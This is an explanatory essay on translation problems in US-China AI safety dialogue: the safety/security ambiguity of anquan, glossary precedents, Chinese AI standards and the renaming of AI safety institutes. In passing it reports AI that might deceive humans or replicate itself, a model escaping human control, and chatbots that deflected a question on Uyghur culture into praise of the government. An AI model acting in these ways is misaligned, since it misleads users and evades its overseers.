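# Terminology and translation problems in cross-national AI safety dialogue

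## What can go wrong when AI safety terms cross languages

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Governments, scientists and companies discuss it across languages. Words like "safety", "control" and "red line" each have a history in the language they come from, so two delegations can agree on a sentence but have different ideas of what it commits them to. The exchange between China and the United States gets most of the attention because those two countries lead in building the technology, but the same problem arises between other languages.

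Participants in a dialogue can also blame a translation for a disagreement they would have had in any language. For any disputed term, it helps to ask whether the wording causes the disagreement, or only hides or reveals one that already exists. A good glossary can clear up a misunderstanding about a word, but it can do very little when two governments want different things.

### Who talks to whom, and through which texts

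In diplomacy, a Track I dialogue is a meeting between governments. A Track II dialogue brings together experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments, so they are freer to ask what the other side means by a word. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a CISS essay collection. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes teams that met quietly in neutral countries, continued through a pandemic and two US administrations, and decided that they needed a glossary.

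The discretion was partly meant to help the two governments gain enough confidence to talk directly. The experts had settled on the idea that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons before Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on something close to it in November 2024. A phrase can move from unofficial talks to official ones in this way, though the timing doesn't prove that the officials took the idea from the experts.

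Scientists also carry terms between languages. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the latest International AI Safety Report, and Chinese policy writers draw on it. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and well-connected Beijing think tank, cited it in an essay on relations with the United States, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that follows Chinese AI safety policy for English readers. Companies join in at events such as the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, which officials and firms from China and the United States attended.

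These people's texts reach the other language by different routes. Interpreters translate a speech first, and journalists translate it again. Some policy documents and technical standards come with an official English version, while others have none until an outside translator produces one. Negotiators bargain over a joint statement line by line. Each government also publishes its own account of a meeting, called a readout, and chooses its own English wording, so readouts are often the best place to see where two sides differ.

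### The government talks so far

Biden and Xi announced a channel for consulting on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials held the first meeting in Geneva in May 2024 and discussed AI risks, global governance and other matters of mutual concern, as Sun Chenghao of CISS recounts in the collection by Xiao and colleagues. The nuclear understanding followed in November 2024, and then the official discussion of AI risks stopped. Concordia AI calls the gap a two-year freeze. Both sides still said they would keep advancing cooperation on AI after a leaders' meeting in Busan in 2025, with Donald Trump back in office.

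Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's official English report, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York. Xi made a state visit to Washington immediately afterwards, from 23 to 25 September, and the two countries agreed to establish an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*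 (2026).

Even the word "first" can mislead. China's Commerce Ministry accurately described the New York conversation as the first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. The headlines of Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) and CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* ("Commerce Ministry: China and the US held their first dialogue on artificial intelligence") leave out the mechanism. Someone who read only the headlines, in either language, would conclude that the two countries had never held a dialogue on AI before, although they had already done so in Geneva.

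The American and Chinese announcements have become more alike over three years. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* compared the two accounts of the 2023 meeting, and the same comparison can be made for 2026. The American wording for September comes from a White House fact sheet, which Berkowitz (2026) summarised for Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese wording comes from the official list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

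| Agreement | American wording | Chinese official English |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | talks to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" | "establishing a dialogue between governments on artificial intelligence" |
| May 2026 | talks on "AI protocols" (Bessent) | "dialogue between the two governments on this issue" |
| September 2026 | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to AI" |

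In the top row, the White House named risk and safety as the purpose of the dialogue, while Xinhua mentioned only that there was a dialogue. Translation did not cause this difference. By September 2026 the two governments were publishing almost the same sentences, apart from the name of the technology.

### Four ways a term can fail

The simplest problem arises when a word in one language corresponds to two words in another. Anquan (安全) means both safety and security, so anyone translating it into English has to choose between them. In Concordia AI's English summary of the views of Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong, Cai favours exchanges on "safety-incident reporting" and warns against using "AI security" to justify restrictions on civilian technology. The original Chinese very probably uses anquan for both, which would mean that the translator introduced the distinction.

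Ambiguous English words cause the same problem in Chinese. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", which can mean before November or no later than the end of it. Sputnik's *白宮：中美兩國元首同意將相關新興技術稱為“超級智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian news agency, has 11 yue qian (11月前, "before November"), while Xinhua's official list has "in November". The ambiguity of "by" thus left Chinese readers with two incompatible dates for the same meeting.

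Sometimes two terms match in the dictionary but mean different things. Trump, for example, dislikes the term "AI" and prefers "super intelligence", or SI, as a name for the whole technology. Sputnik translated this as chaoji zhineng (超级智能, "super-grade intelligence"), which is a correct dictionary match. But AI researchers have long used "superintelligence" for something narrower, a hypothetical system far more capable than people. Both senses appear in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which explains that super intelligence just refers to AI and a few paragraphs later quotes a former Anthropic researcher accusing companies of racing to "self-improving superintelligence".

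This confusion can also arise within a single language. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), published in The Straits Times, reported Bessent's 10 November speech in New York as describing a dialogue on "superintelligence", spelled as one word, as researchers spell it. A reader could reasonably think the two governments planned to discuss only machines that outthink humanity. Xinhua's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) instead used "artificial intelligence", which departs from Bessent's words but is arguably the better guide to what he meant.

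A term may also have no settled English equivalent, so its translation can vary even within one state news agency. On the evening of 26 September, Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) mentioned a new "trade council", a literal translation of maoyi lishihui (贸易理事会). Three hours later, Xinhua's official list called the same body the "Board of Trade", the name the Americans use. The "consensus" on outcomes in the earlier headline had also become "deliverables and understandings". Inconsistency over a trade body's name is unlikely to cause harm, and Xinhua had a known English name to adopt, but newer AI terms often have no such name.

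A literal translation can lose the administrative or political meaning a word has in its original language, and this last failure is the hardest to spot because the translation looks complete. Hongxian (红线, "red line") is a routine word in Chinese administration for a limit that must not be crossed. In English-language diplomacy, a red line tends to sound like a threat. When Sun Chenghao writes, in English, that China and the United States should identify "mutually acceptable red lines" for AI in nuclear command systems, some American readers will think he means an exchange of ultimatums, while some Chinese readers will think he means a set of rules.

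### Whether the words are the problem

The argument over "super intelligence" is a good test because translation played almost no part in it. Both governments published English texts. The White House stated that the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as super intelligence. Asked about this, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China attaches importance to the US position and "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's English report, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). An unofficial version in ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) has "respects the U.S. formulation" instead. In neither version does China adopt the term, and China's own list kept "AI" throughout. The two governments had a real but small difference over whether they had agreed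 on the name, and it did not stop them from announcing the same dialogue and the same channel.

The term "incident" probably deserves more attention than it gets. It appears in both the American and Chinese texts, so a translator would pass over it, but the shared wording may hide a disagreement that different wording would have exposed. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear what kind of incident would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would tell the other. Xiao Qian of CISS warns that governments may struggle to tell a malfunctioning AI system from a deliberate attack. If one government counts a malfunction as an incident and the other counts only an attack, the channel could go unused when it is needed.

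The term "AI" has the same problem on a larger scale. Brookings observed that in many US-China meetings it means nothing specific and can refer to anything from self-driving cars and face-swapping apps to a robot apocalypse. Two governments can therefore agree to an "AI dialogue" without settling what it will cover until someone has to write the agenda. In May 2026 the two sides described rather different agendas. Bessent wanted to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, spoke of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off, which suggests a wider set of topics. Better translation would have made this difference easier to see but would not have reduced it.

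Some disputes are not caused by language. Bessent said in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But in the same speech he said "our interests will not always coincide", a line that ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) takes from CNBC. Export controls on advanced chips are the clearest case. China objects to them and Washington keeps tightening them, although both sides know precisely which chips are in dispute.

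Other cases fall in between, because the two sides may disagree about who has the right to define a term. Cai Cuihong supports exchanging methods for evaluating models and reporting incidents, but in Concordia AI's English version of her argument, China would not accept "being folded passively into" risk-assessment frameworks that the United States defines alone. Her objection is to who wrote the definitions, so even a flawless Chinese translation of an American risk framework would not meet it. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams partly avoided this problem for their first six terms by comparing definitions that each government's agencies had already published, rather than trying to write shared ones.

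## One Chinese word for both safety and security

Engineers who write in English mostly use "safety" for the requirement that a system must not harm its surroundings, and "security" for the requirement that threats must not harm the system. A driverless car has a safety problem if it fails to notice a pedestrian, and a security problem if a thief can unlock it with a laptop. The Chinese word anquan (安全, from characters meaning "calm" and "whole") covers both, so rengong zhineng anquan (人工智能安全) is the ordinary term for both AI safety and AI security.

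Chinese speakers can sometimes make the meaning of anquan clear by changing the noun in front of it. Food safety is shipin anquan (食品安全, "foodstuff anquan") and food security is liangshi anquan (粮食安全, "grain anquan"). But shengwu anquan (生物安全, "biological anquan") covers both biosafety and biosecurity. When the phrase appeared in a 2024 policy decision, the Communist Party's official translators used both English words, "biosafety and biosecurity". Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quotes the decision in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024). He writes "safety/security" himself where the Chinese is ambiguous.

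English usage is less consistent than the definitions suggest. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in critical systems, suggested separating the words by the direction of the harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates them by intent, with safety dealing with accidents and security with attacks. It gives the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, which the receiver recalculates to detect changes caused by noise. A checksum doesn't protect against someone who alters the message on purpose, because that person can calculate a new one to match. Security therefore needs a different tool, such as a code that depends on a secret key.

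The two definitions usually agree, but they classify misuse differently. If a terrorist asks a chatbot how to grow a pathogen and the chatbot answers, this is a safety problem by direction, because the harm runs from the system to its surroundings, but a security problem by intent, because the terrorist meant to cause harm. The 2025 International AI Safety Report counts malicious use under safety, as Lin and colleagues point out. English speakers haven't agreed on which word to use, so a translator who finds anquan in a Chinese sentence about AI and biological weapons can't look up the right one.

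### A proposal to split the word

Xingyu Zhao of Wuhan University's School of Cyber Science and Engineering proposes that computer scientists and engineers keep anquan for safety and use anbao (安保) for security. Zhao's proposal, *Not All anquan Is the Same*, came out in Chinese and English in May 2026. Anbao comes from anquan baowei (安全保卫, "safety guarding") and usually refers to protecting people and places. Zhao's example is an anbao liaison mechanism that the Chinese embassy in Peru set up with the Peruvian police and an association of Chinese companies.

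Zhao starts from engineering standards, which already treat safety and security as different jobs. An international guide for standards writers, ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Engineers in this tradition list hazards, estimate failure rates and try to show that the remaining risk is low enough. ISO/IEC 27000 defines information security as preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Its engineers think about who might attack, try to break in themselves and control access. The established Chinese names have anquan on both sides:

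| Standard | What it deals with | Established Chinese term | Zhao's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, ISO 26262 | faults in safety-related electronics, including in cars | gongneng anquan (功能安全, "functional anquan") | unchanged |
| ISO 21448 | harm from a driving system that has no fault but isn't good enough, or that people misuse in foreseeable ways | yuqi gongneng anquan (预期功能安全, "intended-function anquan") | unchanged |
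| ISO/IEC 27001 | managing the protection of information | xinxi anquan (信息安全, "information anquan") | xinxi anbao (信息安保) |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | managing an organisation's cyber risk | wangluo anquan (网络安全, "network anquan") | wangluo anbao (网络安保) |

These compounds work reasonably well within one field, although they are not always translated consistently. Three Chinese vehicle standards have "information anquan" in their Chinese titles and "cybersecurity" in their English ones. Discussing how the fields overlap is harder. "Security-informed safety", the practice of taking attackers into account when arguing that a system is safe, becomes "anquan informed by anquan" in Chinese, and "safety-security co-assurance" becomes "anquan-anquan co-assurance". Chinese also has no general word that means only security, since neither "information anquan" nor "network anquan" covers guarding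 a building or vetting a supplier.

Zhao's most detailed example is a self-driving car. The manufacturer presents a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, that the car has a safeguard for every hazardous situation the engineers identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check meant to verify software updates and installs one that changes a threshold in the car's perception system. The car might now ignore something it would previously have braked for. This security failure invalidates the safety argument, even if the original hazard analysis was sound. If the Chinese review documents call both safety and security problems anquan wenti (安全问题, "anquan problems"), Zhao thinks reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and not think to ask for a model of likely attackers, evidence that the signature check works, or controls on the software supply chain.

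This is plausible, but the case is hypothetical. Zhao doesn't report a real review that missed an attack because of the vocabulary, or an experiment comparing reviewers who had one word with reviewers who had two. Zhao accepts that Chinese researchers know the difference between the concepts, but argues that they have to explain it again each time, and that a checklist, a database field or a course title has no room for the explanation. That seems right for databases and indexes, but less certain for experienced car engineers talking in person. English-speaking engineers have always had both words and still find joint work on safety and security hard. Nikita Johnson and Tim Kelly, whom Zhao cites, attribute this partly to differences in process, language and professional philosophy between the safety and security communities.

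Anbao works better than the other available words because it is short, combines easily with other words, and is close enough to anquan for a reader to guess what it means. Anfang (安防, "safety defence") makes people think of cameras and burglar alarms. Baomixing (保密性, "secrecy") covers only confidentiality, and anquan fanghu (安全防护, "safety protection") is too long to build other terms from.

Zhao expects three objections and regards entrenched usage as the most serious. China has a Cybersecurity Law and a Data Security Law with anquan in their names, as well as textbooks, degree subjects and professional qualifications. Zhao wouldn't rename any of them. New papers and project documents would give the official name and add the new term beside it, and the habit would spread or die out depending on whether people found it useful. Zhao adds that old names embedded in forms and databases make the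 change more urgent, because copying them also copies the ambiguity.

Another objection is that anbao doesn't sound like a computing term, but "firewall" came from building and "sandbox" from children's play. Zhao likes the word's public connotations because attacks on cars and factories are public matters. In reply to the complaint that safety and security are too entangled to separate, Zhao compares them to causes and symptoms in medicine, which doctors need separate words for because one leads to the other.

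Zhao doesn't discuss one drawback of the reply on entrenched usage. For some years, anquan would mean "security" in laws and standards but only "safety" in papers by people who had adopted the proposal. Zhao's rule that authors should put the English word in brackets at first use would help, but only in documents whose authors follow it.

### Nuclear experts already have two words

The nuclear industry is probably the best precedent, although Zhao doesn't use it. Chinese nuclear specialists distinguish he anquan (核安全, nuclear safety) from he anbao (核安保, nuclear security). Both terms are in the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), which experts from China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States compiled in four languages. China coordinated work on the first edition, published in 2015.

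The glossary uses the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) definition of nuclear safety: proper operating conditions, the prevention of accidents and the mitigation of their consequences, to protect people and the environment from undue radiation risks. Its security chapter has entries for dirty bombs, theft and the rule that two authorised people must be present, but none for "nuclear security" itself. The IAEA's 2018 safety glossary defines nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts. This distinguishes security from safety by intent, as Lin and colleagues propose for AI. The IAEA also recognises that the two overlap. It counts access controls as "security for safety" because a locked door keeps out thieves and also reduces the risk of an accident.

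Other languages have had to solve the same problem, and several of them started with a single everyday word:

| Language | Everyday words | Nuclear safety | Nuclear security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | anquan (安全) | he anquan (核安全) | he anbao (核安保) |
| French | sûreté, sécurité | sûreté nucléaire | sécurité nucléaire |
| German | Sicherheit | nukleare Sicherheit | nukleare Sicherung |
| Spanish | seguridad | seguridad tecnológica nuclear | seguridad física nuclear |
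| Russian | bezopasnost (безопасность) | yadernaya bezopasnost (ядерная безопасность) | fizicheskaya yadernaya bezopasnost (физическая ядерная безопасность) |
| Japanese | anzen (安全), sekyuriti (セキュリティ) | genshiryoku anzen (原子力安全) | kaku sekyuriti (核セキュリティ) |
| Korean | anjeon (안전), boan (보안), anbo (안보) | wonjaryeok anjeon (원자력 안전) | haek anbo (핵안보) |

Spanish and Russian use one word for both and add an adjective, as in the title of the IAEA's *Glosario de seguridad nuclear tecnológica y física del OIEA* (2022), where safety is "technological" and security is "physical". These adjectives wouldn't work well for AI, since attacks on models are rarely physical. German forms a second noun from the same root, and Japanese borrows the English word "security". Zhao's word, *anbao*, has relatives in Korean and Japanese, but they have more to do with military matters than with software. The Korean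 *anbo*, written with the same two characters, mostly means national security, and in Japanese the same characters are shorthand for the security treaty with the United States.

Separate words for safety and security don't always prevent confusion. In French, nuclear engineers use *sûreté* for safety and *sécurité* for security, while civil aviation does the reverse. A French translator working on AI has to know which tradition a speaker comes from. Even specialists who share a vocabulary can misunderstand each other. When the IAEA merged its safety and security terms into a joint glossary in 2022, it warned users that the same term can have different meanings in its safety standards and its security guidance.

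Chinese official writing is a harder test for Zhao's proposal, because it hasn't always kept the nuclear terms for safety and security distinct. China's 2016 progress report on nuclear security, which covers physical protection and highly enriched uranium, uses he anquan for "nuclear security" and calls the Nuclear Security Summit he anquan fenghui (核安全峰会). Three years later the government published a white paper, Zhongguo de he anquan (中国的核安全), and China Daily's bilingual text (2019) translates the same term as "nuclear safety". Yet the white paper's list of treaties in this field, given in full in a bilingual repost, includes the conventions on nuclear terrorism and on the physical protection of nuclear material, which are security treaties by the IAEA's definition.

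Specialists were already using he anbao by then, so the government could have written it but evidently saw no need to. This is somewhat encouraging for Zhao, because it shows that a technical community can adopt anbao without waiting for a law to change. Diplomats have less reason for encouragement because they read government documents more often than engineering papers, and reference works don't help them much either. The IAEA lists its joint glossary in English, French and Spanish, and the newest Chinese edition on its list is a safety glossary from 2007.

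### How official English switches between the two

Foreign officials usually encounter *anquan* after someone has chosen an English word for it. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) is a good example because it has an official English text. TC260 is the committee under China's internet regulator that writes many of the country's AI standards. The framework lists AI risks and suggests countermeasures.

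The English title uses "safety", and the introduction promises to prevent "AI safety risks", but the part on the framework's approach to risk is headed "Safety and security risks". The classification that follows returns to "AI safety risks". Further down, under the heading "AI's inherent safety risks", careless data collection poses "security risks". A later part on governance measures again calls for governing "safety and security" risks together. The Chinese very probably has anquan in all these places, so an English reader can learn about the translators' habits from the variation, but little about the policy.

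The switching partly follows English usage. The translators used fixed phrases such as "supply chain security" and "national security" where English has them, and mostly used "safety" elsewhere. As a result, TC260 lists threats to "ideological security" under "information and content safety", alongside threats to citizens' lives and property. Sheehan, writing about the same sort of political control, calls it "content security". To English speakers, "content safety" sounds like protecting children from violent videos, while "content security" sounds more like censorship.

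The same list of "inherent safety risks" includes foreign export restrictions that could cut China off from chips and software. An American negotiator who agreed to discuss "AI safety risks" on the basis of the title might be surprised to find US trade policy among them. A different translation wouldn't take the restrictions off the list, because China does regard them as a threat.

One Chinese word in China's rules for chatbots has been translated into English in three ways. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) has its own English title, which begins "Basic security requirements". Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) changed this to "safety", explaining that the text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse, but used "security risks" in a clause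 on malware and biological or chemical weapons. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, uses "safety and security" in its translation of the standard's list of risks.

CSET's reasoning is defensible for most of the document, but it fits the top of that list badly because incitement to overthrow the socialist system has little in common with an accident.

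### What the word covers in practice

Anquan also has a political sense, as in guojia anquan (国家安全), which means national or state security. According to Decoding China's *Security* (2025), a dictionary entry by J. Hellström on Communist Party usage, guojia anquan ultimately means protecting the Party's hold on power, and it extends to culture and ideology. This is Hellström's interpretation, but it has some basis in law. The definition in the 2015 National Security Law lists the state's power to govern first, followed by sovereignty, unity, the welfare of the people and sustainable development. So when Chinese officials talk about AI anquan, they could mean preventing a car from malfunctioning, a server from being hacked or a chatbot from criticising the Party.

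Analysts disagree about how much the shared word matters. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu AI, signed the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺, rengong zhineng anquan chengnuo). They promised a system for testing models, which the English version linked to "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of Carnegie saw in the commitments a surprising consensus between leading developers in China and abroad on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risks. Alex Colville of the China Media Project replied in 2025 that Singer was reading a foreign meaning into the Chinese word.

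Colville's main evidence is a national standard for generative AI that the regulator released in March 2025, to take effect that November. Companies have to file a model with the regulator and pass its tests before they can launch it. The standard has 31 risks and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which developers update every month. Both numbers were already in the text that TC260 published in February 2024, which shows how the risks break down:

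| Group of risks | Number of risks | Test questions for each risk, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful output in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 |

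Political offences come first: subverting state power, harming the image of the state, separatism. But the same group also has terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which companies elsewhere filter too. The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, of which 400 belong to the first group, and developers can distribute the rest as they like. The keyword filters lean further towards politics, with at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. (In the 2024 text these figures are recommendations, although every model has to have a question bank.)

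TC260 also requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and answer at least 95% of a sample of permitted ones, which include questions about China's political system, beliefs and history. So a developer can't pass by making the chatbot silent on politics, and has to get it to produce acceptable answers.

The clearest evidence of what counts as unacceptable is a set of sample questions that Colville found. One of the main bodies behind the standard helped write them, and the sellers marketed them as a supplement to it. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, for exchange programmes on preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised government policy instead. Alibaba's Qwen3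 recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. A handful of prompts can't show how often the models behave like this, but the answers are what one would expect from the sample questions.

All this is good evidence of what anquan means in the rules that Chinese companies have to satisfy, but weaker evidence of what it means in the pledge. Colville points out that ten of the 17 signatories had input into the standard, and infers that they probably meant the same thing by anquan in both documents. That may be right, but the organisations that drafted the 2024 text also include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Sheehan describes as one of China's most prolific producers of technical AI safety research, and Zhipu, the first Chinese company to sign an international set of frontier safety commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These organisations work on both censorship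 requirements and catastrophic risks, so we can't tell which they had in mind just from their names on a document.

The 2024 text contains a clause that Colville doesn't discuss. It tells companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. An AI safety researcher in London or San Francisco would recognise all of these concerns. But none of them is among the 31 risks, so developers don't have to write any test questions about them.

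Carnegie's evidence is mostly about change over time. Sheehan traces how concern about extreme risks spread from Chinese computer scientists, who were writing about an uncontrollable "intelligence explosion" by 2021, to Party documents in 2024. One of these documents lists AI anquan after food and drug safety and biosecurity, and covers AI-generated content in a separate section. That is a strong reason to think anquan didn't mean censorship in that passage, though Sheehan admits that official commentaries gave a mixed picture of what it did mean. He also observed that China's leading AI companies had published relatively little safety research, which makes a pledge by companies weaker evidence than papers by scientists.

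Version 2.0 of the framework came out after Colville's article and strengthens Carnegie's case. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that the new version has more detail on terrorists who might use AI to obtain weapons knowledge, new attention to the misuse of open-source models, and measures against losing control of advanced systems. Hong Yanqing, a Chinese law scholar, called the extreme risks one of the most important updates. Hong is also listed as a drafter of the 2024 chatbot requirements.

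But the framework isn't binding, and Sheehan and Singer agree with Colville that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far and will probably remain the priority. Their findings can both be right, since Colville looks at what the regulator enforces, where political concerns come first, while Sheehan and Singer look at what Chinese experts and officials have begun to worry about, which increasingly overlaps with foreign concerns. Singer's reading of the pledge as a consensus on catastrophic risk is the weakest part of the Carnegie case, and Colville's suggestion that the pledge puts political security first also goes beyond the evidence.

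Zhao's two words wouldn't resolve this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what counts as a harm. Beijing sees a chatbot that encourages Taiwanese independence as a system that harms its surroundings, so under Zhao's definitions it would still be an anquan failure, in the same category as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. Binding tests for weapons knowledge or self-replication would be much better evidence of convergence than any wording. Such tests could come through a formal standard for grading AI risks, which TC260 invited organisations to help draft ten days after releasing version 2.0.

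## The changing names of government AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, government bodies that would test the most capable models for dangerous abilities. Other governments set up similar bodies, mostly with similar names. Britain and the United States have since dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, and the international network that connects the institutes has dropped it too.

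| Date | Body | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Britain | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | United States | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| December 2025 | International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| Autumn 2026 | United States | CAISI | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

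Some observers saw these changes as a retreat from safety, while others replied that the technical work continued as before. Readers who rely on translations may be unable to follow this debate, because one of the four name changes can disappear in Chinese.

### Britain: from safety to security

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the British name change on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. The new name would reflect a focus on serious risks "with security implications", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Its examples were AI that helps people develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, commit fraud or abuse children. All of these involve deliberate harm, so "security" is a reasonable name if that word refers to attacks and "safety" refers to accidents.

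Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The UK government's official register of government bodies fits their account. Its *AI Safety Institute* entry lists the old body as closed on 14 February 2025, with "changed_name" as the reason.

But the scope did change somewhat. The institute gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office (the interior ministry), and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls this a significant departure from its 2023 launch goal of exploring all the risks. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee that his department was dealing with bias through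 other programmes.

Part of the letter also fits the new name rather badly. Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain could not ignore this. Harm that a model causes without an attacker is a safety problem by almost anyone's definition, and the AI Security Institute was still concerned with it.

Even English speakers read the new name in different ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* reported, under the heading "AI Safety Is Dead, Long Live AI Security", that the institute would now devote itself to countering AI cyber threats. That is what "security" usually means to people who protect computers, but it leaves out most of the government's list. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, saw a turn towards defence,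 and its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) points to the partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory. This reading has better support, since the government made national security a founding principle of its approach to AI.

### The United States: two new names in 16 months

The US AI Safety Institute almost kept the word "safety" in its new name. On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on a draft press release that used that name and left the body's responsibilities largely unchanged. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would instead become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

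Lutnick's explanation was more political than Kyle's. He said people had for too long used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security", and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. He also promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards" (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) found the language somewhat contradictory and described the new emphasis as a move from safety to "secure innovation".

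The centre's tasks are better evidence than the speech. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) says that the older American and British institutes tested models for biological and cyber abilities that an attacker could use, and studied how developers might argue that a system is safe. Lutnick's department gave CAISI much the same testing to do, in the form of voluntary evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also gave CAISI jobs that have little to do with whether a model is dangerous, including opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring American dominance of international standards. The word "demonstrable" probably leaves less room than Kyle's letter does for harms that nobody has yet shown, such as a model escaping human control.

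Commentators disagreed in the same way as in Britain. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported a shift towards national security and deregulation. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* included a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute’s core mission under a new name".

The next change came from President Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". On 29 September 2026, he signed an executive order to replace the second term with the first, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order applies to the executive branch's non-statutory documents and defines Super Intelligence as whatever the US Code already calls artificial intelligence.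 In law, the centre's subject therefore stayed the same. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also kept its list of tasks almost word for word. The main difference on NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is "SI" where the 2025 text had "AI".

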